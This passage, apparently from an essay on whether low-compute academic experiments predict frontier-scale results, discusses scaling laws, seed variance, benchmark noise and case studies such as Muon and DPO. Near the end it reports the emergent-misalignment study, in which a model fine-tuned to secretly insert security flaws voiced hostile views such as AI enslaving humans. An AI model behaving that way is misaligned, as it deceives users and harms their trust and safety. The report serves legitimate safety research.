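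For each design, the team trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They used 128 random settings per size for pre-norm and about 510 at the two smaller sizes for post-norm. They fitted laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. The total compute equals about five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Four H100s at 40% utilisation could do all the training, including the extra needed to decay the learning rate, in a little over two weeks, although small models probably achieve lower utilisation.

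Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and its good settings hardly became more common as models grew. Pre-norm scaled better over the tested sizes, but the prediction for larger models depended on an assumption about e, the loss that no amount of scaling removes. In the extrapolated curves, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own e, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared the same one.

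The team sensibly chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data, but they already knew the right answer. A severe test would apply the method to an open design question and publish its answer before anyone trains the large models that could check it.

### Why extrapolation magnifies small errors

The constant e is hard to estimate from small models because their loss is so far above it. Much of that loss comes from the models being small and having seen little text, so many different values of e fit the results about equally well. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit with independent samples of runs, the fitted laws agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, and the estimates of e varied widely.

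*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted Hoffmann's law to a partial reconstruction of the original data and got different constants, including an e of 1.817 instead of 1.693. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both versions predict a loss of 2.53. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.79 and the refitted version 1.88. That gap of 0.08 is nearly as large as the 0.10 improvement that the original predicts from unlimited further scaling. Two laws that give nearly the same predictions at a scale universities can afford can therefore give very different forecasts at the frontier.

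The form of the scaling law is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Hoffmann's exponents with an interaction between model size and the amount of training text, like the one in Kaplan's formula. When fitted to a full grid of runs, it did about as well as Hoffmann's formula on the most distant extrapolations. When fitted to a sparser selection of runs, its error was about a sixth of Hoffmann's. This matters most to groups that have the compute for only a sparse selection.

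### Laboratories extrapolate from small runs too

Companies can't avoid these problems by doing everything at full scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says extensive tuning is not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. OpenAI built training methods that behave predictably across sizes, then fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c to models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is compute and c plays the same role as e above. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. According to the report, the prediction was highly accurate. DeepSeek made a similar forecast for its 67-billion-parameter model.

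A ten-thousandth of the estimated compute for Grok 4 would be 5 × 10²² FLOP, only two or three times what four H100s can do in 150 days. So the smallest runs in a laboratory's forecast are not far beyond a university's means. But OpenAI also knew the recipe for the large model, used it for the small models too, and could check the forecast by finishing the run. An outside group that doesn't know the recipe can only study a different one and hope the results carry over.

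OpenAI's forecast also covered only one number, the loss of one recipe. It did not predict which of two recipes would do better, or what the model would be able to do at that loss. An earlier study by Lourie and other colleagues found that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of practical tasks. Researchers still dispute whether some abilities appear suddenly in large models or only seem to.

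### Which small-scale results carry over

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated Narang's exercise with 19 newer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model with three seeds to see how much its average score on 12 standard tests varied by chance. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found two modifications reliably better than the baseline and five reliably worse. The better of the two gained only 0.9 percentage points, about four times the standard deviation between seeds.

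They then trained a selection at 3 billion parameters. Nine modifications finished, and all nine moved the score in the same direction as at the smaller size. But among the seven that had seemed to help, the correlation between the rankings at the two sizes was slightly negative (−0.27). HybridNorm, one of the two reliable improvements at the smaller size, could not be trained at the larger one. All three of its runs broke down at about the same point, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The team used one training recipe for every modification, and a recipe tuned for HybridNorm might have worked.

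Small experiments can therefore be trusted to show the direction of an effect, and to rank two designs when the gap between them is large compared with the noise. They are much less reliable for close rankings. They are less reliable still for the exact size of an improvement, the best ratio of text to parameters, and the loss at a distant scale, unless someone checks these on larger models. The evidence is modest even for directions, since Zhao's team increased the size only 2.5 times.

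Small models may also fail in different ways from large ones. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compares image classifiers with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters. If the largest models had made only a subset of the smallest models' mistakes, the overlap between their errors would have been 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.35, so the largest models got some images wrong that the smallest got right. A researcher who studies a small model's errors to learn about a large model will probably find some that the large model doesn't make.

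Lourie and colleagues also recommend their method only for questions about the model itself, such as its architecture or optimiser, with the training text held fixed. They judge designs by loss, relying on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text with the same loss have much the same abilities. Their own models fit this pattern on a few tasks, but Zhao's results include an exception. All the models in that study trained on the same text, yet one that replaced the usual way of weighing earlier tokens with a function called a sigmoid scored 16 points below the baseline on the tests, even though its loss was only 2.4% higher. Testing the abilities of small models directly would have caught this, and it takes very little compute compared with training them.

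The restriction to fixed text is more serious for studying frontier systems. If researchers change the training data, two models with the same loss may have quite different abilities, and Lourie and colleagues offer no measure to replace loss. Much of what outsiders want to know about frontier models concerns data, such as whether puzzle books taught a model to solve crosswords. Careful tuning does not yet make small models a reliable guide to those questions.

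## Is a replicated small experiment better evidence than a single frontier training run?

A university group can repeat an experiment on small models dozens of times, but the result may not hold for large ones. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run normally does that run once. If the small experiment and the large run disagree about which of two methods is better, the result with the smaller total error is more reliable. The small experiment's total error includes any error from applying its result at frontier scale.

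### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark contains a limited sample of questions, and a different sample would give a different score. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N) for a model that answers a share S of N questions correctly. A score of 70% therefore has a margin of 9 points on 100 questions and 0.9 points on 10,000.

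Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI systems operate a computer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same 50 tasks five times. Its average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between attempts. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty here, a standard error of about 4 points by Madaan's formula. Other systems are less consistent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 attempts by AI agents in which single evaluation runs differed in score by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

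Testers can reduce both errors without training anything, by adding questions or asking them again. Differences between training seeds are harder to deal with, because only another training run reveals them. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in small grid worlds, separates these sources of variance in one formula. With test questions in place of its maps, the formula is

Var(mean score) = σ²(seed)/n_s + σ²(seed × question)/(n_s n_q) + σ²(answer)/(n_s n_q n_r) + σ²(question)/n_q

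Here n_s is the number of training runs, n_q the number of questions and n_r the number of answers to each question. The seed × question term covers cases where a question happens to be easier for one run than for another. Extra questions shrink every term except σ²(seed)/n_s. With only one training run, that term stays at σ²(seed) however long the benchmark is. When testers compare two methods on the same questions, σ²(question)/n_q drops out because a hard question is hard for both.

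Few researchers repeat training runs with different seeds, even well below frontier scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for most of its models. It notes that this is uncommon in pretraining comparisons and cites two recent ones, at 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method only once. *SPICE* (2026) uses one seed throughout because its team preferred to use its compute for tuning hyperparameters. That is reasonable, since untuned small models can be very misleading, but it leaves σ²(seed) unmeasured.

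### An invented comparison

Suppose that methods A and B each have a standard deviation between training seeds, s_A and s_B, and that researchers train n_A and n_B models with them. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is

SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

If both methods have the same s and the same n, this is s × √(2/n).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that scores on some benchmark vary between training runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 0.8 points at either scale, and that there are enough questions and repeated answers for other errors to be negligible. A company trains one frontier model with each of two methods, so the standard error of the difference between them is 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 points. A university group trains twenty small models with each method and gets a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/20) = 0.25 points. But the group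 wants to know the difference at frontier scale, which may be larger or smaller. If the typical size of that change, the transfer error, is t, the group's total error is √(0.25² + t²), which is smaller than the company's if t is below about 1.10 points.

The answer changes if large models vary less between seeds than small ones.

| Seed standard deviation of frontier runs | Standard error with one frontier run per method | The small study has the smaller error if t is below |
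|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 points | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 points | 0.28 | 0.13 |

At 0.2 points, the small study is unlikely to be the better evidence. Using 200 small runs per method would raise the limit on t from 0.13 to 0.27, but adding runs does not reduce t itself.

Which experiment is better evidence therefore depends on the seed variation of frontier runs and the transfer error, and researchers seldom measure either. A company with one run per method cannot calculate a standard deviation across seeds. The university group can measure the seed variation of its small models very well and still know nothing about the transfer error.

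The example also favors the frontier side, because it assumes a second run. Companies usually train a model only with the recipe they have chosen, so the obvious comparison is with their previous model, which differs in many other ways.

### How much do training seeds matter?

The invented values are realistic. Madaan and colleagues, a team that included three people from Meta, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs differed only in their random starting parameters. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,165 school science questions, and 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions that ask for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The same ten models therefore fit the top or bottom row of the table, depending on the test. All ten were trained on the text in the same order, so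 these figures probably understate the variation between runs that also differ in order.

These ten runs took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier run, but it would take four H100s almost two years. University groups have mostly studied the effects of random seeds on smaller models.

An early example is *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which provided 25 copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, trained with different seeds. Other researchers could then check whether a finding about BERT held for more than one copy. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) showed on five deep-learning tasks that the data sample, the starting parameters and the choice of hyperparameters all markedly affect results. An ideal comparison would repeat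 the whole process many times, including the tuning. The paper found that researchers can get close to this with about 1/51 of the compute if they vary as many of the other sources of randomness as possible.

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues applied the idea to models that generate text. They added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes of the Pythia research models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run used a different seed for both the starting parameters and the composition of the text batches. Of the fifty runs, 48 behaved much alike, and accuracy improved with size as expected. Measures of how the models represent grammar and meaning internally also developed almost identically at every size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. For that kind of question, the transfer error over this range of sizes seems small.

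The other two runs, both at the largest size, had sudden loss spikes during training and ended with unusually poor accuracy. If two runs in ten go wrong like this, a comparison of two methods with one run each has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. If two in fifty do, the chance is 8%. Ten runs are far too few to tell which rate applies to larger models, and a developer watching the loss would probably notice a spike and intervene. Still, the standard error formula is little help in detecting rare failures, and a group that trained three models at this size could easily have missed them.

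Van der Wal's team also found that runs with similar scores often gave different answers. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers, models that differed only in their seeds ended at about 0.5. A frontier model's failure on a particular question may therefore be an accident of one seed, even if a second run would get nearly the same overall score.

### Gains that vanish in a second evaluation

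Many smaller groups now use reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers, to improve open-weight models at mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), mainly from Tübingen, tested whether the published gains were real. They evaluated the models with the same software and hardware, using the best sampling settings for each model, and repeated the evaluation ten times on small tests and three times on larger ones.

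Single evaluations were very unreliable. The 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. When the team evaluated nine models 20 times each, a model's score varied by up to 15 points between runs. Moving one model between computer clusters changed its average by up to 8 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found similar variation across 16 evaluation seeds, and on some seeds a smaller model matched or beat a larger one.

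The table shows part of the re-test, for models that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by DeepSeek. The ± figures are standard deviations across evaluation runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
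| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The reported gains for the three Open-RS models were 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert's team found no significant improvement in any of them. The team judged that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. The result for FastCuRL is less clear than the team suggests. Its gain on the 2025 questions is 4.7 points with a standard error of 2.0, since the error of a ten-run average is the standard deviation divided by √10. That is borderline once we allow for the number of models the team compared.

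Reinforcement learning did help models that had not already learned to reason. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, one method raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 64.3 to 79.4, although the instruction-following version trained by its maker, Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 82.9. Gains from supervised training on worked solutions also held up, with OpenThinker scoring 30.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 for the model it was trained from.

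This is strong evidence against claims based on a single run of a short test, and it needed no new training. But the team repeated only the evaluations, using one trained model per method. The DeepScaleR result therefore shows that this model is better than its starting point, but it doesn't show that the same method would reliably produce another good model.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, shows how large that gap can be. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on training sets of four sizes. With random seed 42, error seemed to fall steadily as the training set grew, and the improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples was statistically significant across test questions. When the team repeated the training with three new seeds, average error differed across the four sizes by no more than one test question in a thousand. The original confidence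 interval accounted only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

Detecting a modest effect of training can take more runs than most groups would consider. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, trained one configuration three times to measure the noise. It estimated that confirming its largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

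### How often do small models pick the right recipe?

The transfer error is harder to measure, because someone has to train the larger models too. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (a nonprofit) and the University of Washington, measured it at a modest scale. The team used the models of *DataDecide* (2025), which range from 4 million to a billion parameters and were trained on 25 different collections of text. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, the team checked whether the small models ranked the pair in the same order as the billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the same order, and guessing would give 50%.

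Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection 77% of the time, judged by the models' average score over 30 tests. On single tests the rate ranged from 93% for a set of easy science questions to 40% for a set of mathematics problems. Small models solve hardly any of those problems, so their scores give almost no information about which collection is better. Measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, raised the rate from 51% to 90% on one mathematics test and from 77% to 84% for the 30-test average.

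Heineman and colleagues also looked for a way to tell in advance which tests to trust. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), each divided by the average score. Neither predicted decision accuracy well alone, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. Measuring noise this way needs only one training run. To check the measure against variation between runs, the team trained 20 more models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the text in different orders. Tests with noisier checkpoints also varied more between those runs. The 20 runs took 23,000 GPU-hours, or about eight months on four GPUs.

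A laboratory could therefore identify noisy tests from the checkpoints of its only frontier run. But the correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and Heineman's team checked it only at a billion parameters.

Noise also caused some of the apparent failure to transfer. Averaging the last five checkpoints of both the 60-million-parameter and the billion-parameter models raised decision accuracy on the 30-test average from 62% to 77%, but made little difference on most single tests.

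These results are encouraging for research with little compute, particularly because they concern training data, where tuning the hyperparameters of small models offers little help. But decision accuracy counts a mistake between two nearly equal collections the same as a mistake between a good one and a bad one, so it gives no value for t. The results also extend only to a billion parameters, far below frontier scale.

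### Ladders and large effects

A laboratory could fairly object that its largest run is not really a sample of one. Before that run, it can train a series of smaller models at increasing sizes, drop the methods that do worse, and extrapolate from the rest. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from a series like this, and the small share of research compute that goes to final runs suggests that such experiments are routine. If a new method were no better than the old one, it would win at five sizes in a row only about 3% of the time, even with one run at each size. The largest model in the series can also be within a factor of ten or so of the final run, so the transfer error should be much smaller than for a university experiment.

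Heineman's team used a ladder of this kind, with 25 models of 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters, to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The prediction was off by 0.3 points on HellaSwag but by 8.4 points on ARC-Challenge, although the final model was only four times the size of the largest one in the ladder. Ladders therefore reduce the transfer error without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on the test.

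The other good reply is that repeated runs aren't needed to establish a large effect. DeepMind trained Chinchilla once, and its advantage over Gopher was too broad to attribute to random seeds. Smaller studies support this. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared batch sizes on three different text samples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the same batch size won each time by far more than the variation between samples. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) first used single runs, then added two seeds for each method at 3 billion parameters. The large gains on HellaSwag held up, but the effect on a grammar test changed sign between seeds.

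Many of the choices developers face are closer to the grammar test. In Zhao's comparison of 19 architectural changes, the best gained less than a point. If a laboratory tested 20 useless changes once each, with the seed variation of 0.8 points from the invented example, the best would on average seem about 1.5 points better than the baseline. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran the same unchanged training code 693 times on a benchmark for speeding up training. It estimated that a single-seed check would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement.

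Small groups can measure such effects with fewer training runs by testing several changes together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* examined five changes by training 16 chosen combinations of them. Each change was present in eight combinations and absent from the other eight, so every run helped to measure all five. Testing the changes separately with the same precision would have taken 48 runs. The design cannot fully separate the effect of one change from the joint effect of the other four, but it measures noise well when researchers repeat it. With one seed, only the three largest effects stood out, and the standard analysis for unrepeated experiments put the noise at about six times its real size. With a second seed for each combination, the benefit of extra normalisation layers also became clear.

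## Can theory and cheap experiments supply ideas that hold at frontier scale?

University researchers could influence frontier systems by supplying ideas for companies to test at full scale, even without proving anything about those systems. A cheap experiment would then only have to show that an idea is worth the cost of a full-scale test.

### The argument from comparative advantage

In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), two professors who work on AI for video games, argue that academics have a comparative advantage in high-risk exploration. In economics, this means that academics give up less than companies do by pursuing it, even if companies would be better at all kinds of research. They argue that companies reward researchers for trying things that will probably work, because failures cost money, while academics lose less when an experiment fails and can still learn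 from it. High-risk exploration includes working on problems that hardly anyone cares about yet and trying methods that theory suggests shouldn't work. Deep learning came from researchers who kept working on neural networks when there were good theoretical reasons to expect them to fail.

Togelius and Yannakakis are less hopeful about competing on scale. A $50,000 grant buys far too little compute for experiments that fail several times before they work. Doctoral students also need first-author papers, which makes it hard to keep a large team on one project for years. They also concede that some subjects, including language, are hard to study below a certain size. They want universities to reward people for trying and failing, and to stop requiring grants for hiring and promotion, since grant committees favour safe work on popular topics. Both have tenure, as they point out, and the risks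 are greater for a doctoral student.

Sebastian Ruder was more optimistic in *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, a late 2023 essay in his newsletter NLP News. He argues that the first version of a method usually wastes compute and that more efficient versions soon follow. In 2012 a neural network that learned to recognise cats ran on 16,000 processor cores, and a year later three servers with four GPUs each were enough. Automated search for network designs took at least 32,400 GPU-hours at first and less than 16 hours on a single GPU just over a year later. Ruder advises academics to try new methods on a small, representative model and publish the code, so that people with more hardware can take them further.

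Ruder's examples show how quickly a result that took a lot of compute can be repeated with much less, but repeating a result is different from getting it first. He concedes that companies can also scale up the methods that need less compute. Togelius and Yannakakis's argument about incentives is plausible, but they support it with examples, not data. Companies also explore a great deal, since they use most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. If academics have an advantage, it is probably in exploring ideas that no company expects to benefit from soon.

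### Four ideas that reached large models

| Idea | First published test | Test on a larger or more capable model | Who ran the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, an optimiser | Models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, 2024 | 16 billion parameters, then a trillion, 2025 | Moonshot AI |
| Direct preference optimisation | Models of up to about 6 billion parameters, 2023 | 405 billion parameters, 2024 | Meta |
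| Maximal update parametrisation | Small networks, 2021 | 6.7 billion parameters, 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning models, 2025 | OpenAI |

### Muon

The standard optimiser for language models has long been AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed in 2024, adjusts a whole matrix (table) of parameters together. Any matrix of adjustments combines independent directions, each with its own strength. Jordan's group saw that a few directions usually dominate and guessed that the weak ones also matter for learning, so Muon makes the strengths nearly equal. If the matrix of adjustments is USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths, Muon replaces it with something close to UVᵀ.

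Calculating UVᵀ exactly is too slow, so Muon passes the strengths five times through the polynomial

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

GPUs can do this with ordinary matrix multiplications, without first computing the strengths. A direction that starts with a strength of 0.9 ends at about 0.68, and one that starts at 0.01 ends at about 0.70.

Jordan's group tested Muon in a speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. On 15 October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon improved the record speed by 35%. Seven different researchers set the next 12 records, and all of them kept Muon. This is a more severe test than a single paper's comparison. AdamW steps are faster than Muon steps, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have taken the record by switching back. The group also used Muon to train a 1.5-billion-parameter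 model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL in 10 hours on eight H100s, while AdamW took 13.3 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the Muon run would cost $160.

Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, and few universities could have found out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took up the question in February 2025. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text, and that they made two changes to restore it.

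The first was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, because some parameters had grown too large. The other changed the size of Muon's adjustments. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical adjustment is 1/√max(A, B), which is 0.031 if the longer side is 1,024 and 0.008 if it is 16,384, so larger matrices learned too slowly. Liu's team multiplied the adjustment by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes its size the same for every shape and close to AdamW's.

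Moonshot showed the benefit of weight decay by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three and a half days on four H100s at 40% utilisation. A university group could have run this experiment, but it would have needed a reason to look for the problem, which Moonshot found by scaling up.

Liu's team then trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to the results. Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to match its performance. The team searched for AdamW's best hyperparameters and gave Muon the same ones, so the comparison was fair to AdamW. But the fitted curves suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. The loss falls as compute to the power −0.054 for AdamW and −0.052 for Muon. If these exponents held at ten thousand times more compute, Muon would need about 74% as much as AdamW.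 The exponents are rounded, so the figure could be anywhere from 62% to 89%, and extrapolating that far is unreliable anyway.

The most direct evidence at a larger size comes from two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with Muon and the other with AdamW, which the team compared after 1.2 trillion tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, the Muon model scored 37.2 and the AdamW model 29.3. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW model was ahead by 2.1 points on a set of reasoning tasks. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap there is about 13 problems, from one run each.

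Other researchers doubted that Muon could scale much further. *Dion* (2025) estimated that its extra calculations would take about 24 seconds per step for part of a 405-billion-parameter model, mainly because many chips would repeat the same work. Over the million steps of such a run, that would add about nine months. But in July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that they trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Only 32 billion of its parameters are active for any given token, so it is not directly comparable to the model in *Dion*'s estimate. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained with Muon, describes assigning each matrix to one chip, which avoids the repeated work.

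Kimi K2 needed another change because, under Muon, some attention scores kept growing until training became unstable. Language models calculate these scores for pairs of tokens to decide how much attention to pay to earlier tokens. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, describes the fix. After every training step, the company finds the largest score, calculates η = min(t / largest score, 1) for a preset limit t, and shrinks the matrices that produce the scores so that every score is multiplied by η. If the limit were 100 and the largest score 400, η would be 0.25 and the largest score would fall to 100.

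Moonshot's two earlier changes are also in DeepSeek-V4, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). Several companies have chosen Muon for expensive runs, which is good evidence that they expect it to help. But a successful Muon run cannot show how much worse AdamW would have done, and estimates of the advantage vary widely. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* separately tested models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that Muon and similar methods learned 30–40% faster per step than well-tuned AdamW, well short of the near-doubling that Moonshot reported. As with other small experiments, the direction of the effect has held at larger scale better than its size has.

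The explanation for Muon's success is less certain. Liu's team found that over 90% of the matrices trained with Muon had more evenly spread strengths than those trained with AdamW, as the original intuition suggests. But this doesn't show that the even spread causes the improvement. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Muon is Not That Special* that optimisers that randomise the strengths, or even reverse their order, work just as well. Small groups can settle much of this dispute, because explanations of this kind can be tested on small models too.

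### Direct preference optimisation

Developers often use human preferences in post-training. People choose the better of two answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published a derivation that makes the reward model and the reinforcement learning unnecessary.

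Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The model that gets the most reward after the penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Under the usual model of human choice, people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z(x) is hard to calculate, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The developer can therefore train π directly to predict people's choices.

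For example, suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in reward is log 2 − log ½ = log 4, so the predicted chance that people choose the preferred answer is σ(log 4) = 0.8, up from 0.5 before training.

Rafailov's team tested this on models ranging from GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters and was trained to write positive film reviews, to one with about 6 billion. Ruder uses the method as his example of how academic ideas should spread. The code was public and worked with common software, so others quickly applied the method to newer models such as Llama 2 and Zephyr. In 2024, Meta used it to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

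Because the derivation doesn't depend on the size of the model, it gives a better reason to expect transfer than a good score on film reviews. But it shows only that the two procedures have the same ideal solution, so a developer still had to try the method on a large model to see whether they produce equally good models with limited data and imperfect training.

### Maximal update parametrisation

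Theory gave a more precise prediction about the learning rate. The best learning rate falls as models grow, so a developer who tunes it on a small model and reuses it on a large one may ruin the training run. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu of Microsoft worked out how such settings must change with a network's width, the number of values each layer passes on.

In a model of width n, each output of a layer is a sum over n inputs. AdamW changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, and these changes tend to push the output in the same direction instead of cancelling, so the output changes in proportion to n × η. To keep that change the same size as the model gets wider, η has to be proportional to 1/n. If the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.002, the rule gives 0.0000625 at width 8,192, which is 32 times wider. The full method, maximal update parametrisation, has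 similar rules for the starting parameters and for the first and last layers.

In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model performed better than the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the final training. The theory behind the transfer covers changes in the model's width, and the team relied on experiments for changes in depth, batch size and length of training.

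This is the strongest of the four cases for theory, because the formula came before the large experiment and the experiment could have contradicted it. Unlike a fitted scaling law, the formula has no constants to estimate from small models. The case is weak evidence for what universities can do, since the researchers worked at companies, but a theorist with a few GPUs could have done the derivation. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) combines the method with Muon and reports that hyperparameters transfer efficiently there too.

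### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, mostly from nonprofits and universities, published a finding that nobody had derived from theory. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws into code without telling the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

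Their control experiment is the most informative part. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the same code did not produce this behaviour. The behaviour therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, and not only on the flawed code. The study looks like the kind of risky academic idea Togelius and Yannakakis have in mind, because few people would have expected training on bad code to change a model's views about humanity.

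Betley's team could start with GPT-4o, a frontier system of the time, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. They did not have to extrapolate from a small model, but they could not examine GPT-4o's internals. OpenAI's researchers did that in June 2025 and found patterns of internal activity associated with a "misaligned persona". Changing those patterns strengthened or weakened the behaviour, and a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored the model. The researchers also produced the effect in a reasoning model with reinforcement learning.

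### Counting the failures

These four ideas all held up, so they don't show how many others failed. Narang's and Zhao's re-tests of architectural changes suggest that most such changes fail. Jordan describes optimiser research as full of methods that were claimed to beat AdamW but that nobody adopted. He reasons that companies spend billions of dollars on training and would use anything that worked, so the fault must be in the research, most often because it compares new methods with poorly tuned versions of AdamW. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies may also use a method without announcing it or decide that a small gain isn't worth the engineering.

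Even when few new ideas work at frontier scale, small experiments can help a company choose which to test, provided they approve few bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of 100 new ideas work at that scale, and that a small experiment approves 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. On average it approves 1.6 good ideas and 9.8 bad ones, so a company that tests only approved ideas will succeed 14% of the time instead of 2%. If poor tuning raises the false positive rate to 50%, the company will succeed only about 3% of the time, little better than without the experiments. The developer varunneal, who has written about improvements to Muon, quotes Jordan as saying of claims for new optimisers, "I only trust speedruns." Academics can run speedrun contests themselves, though only for methods whose benefits appear in small models.

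The companies' part in these histories also limits what academics can claim. Moonshot modified Muon as well as confirming it, and the version in Kimi K2 has three changes that the speedruns had not shown to be necessary. Companies also choose which ideas to test, and they have most reason to choose those that save money. An idea without commercial value may go untested at scale for a long time, and a company that does test it may not publish the result.

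### Influence is easier to measure than truth

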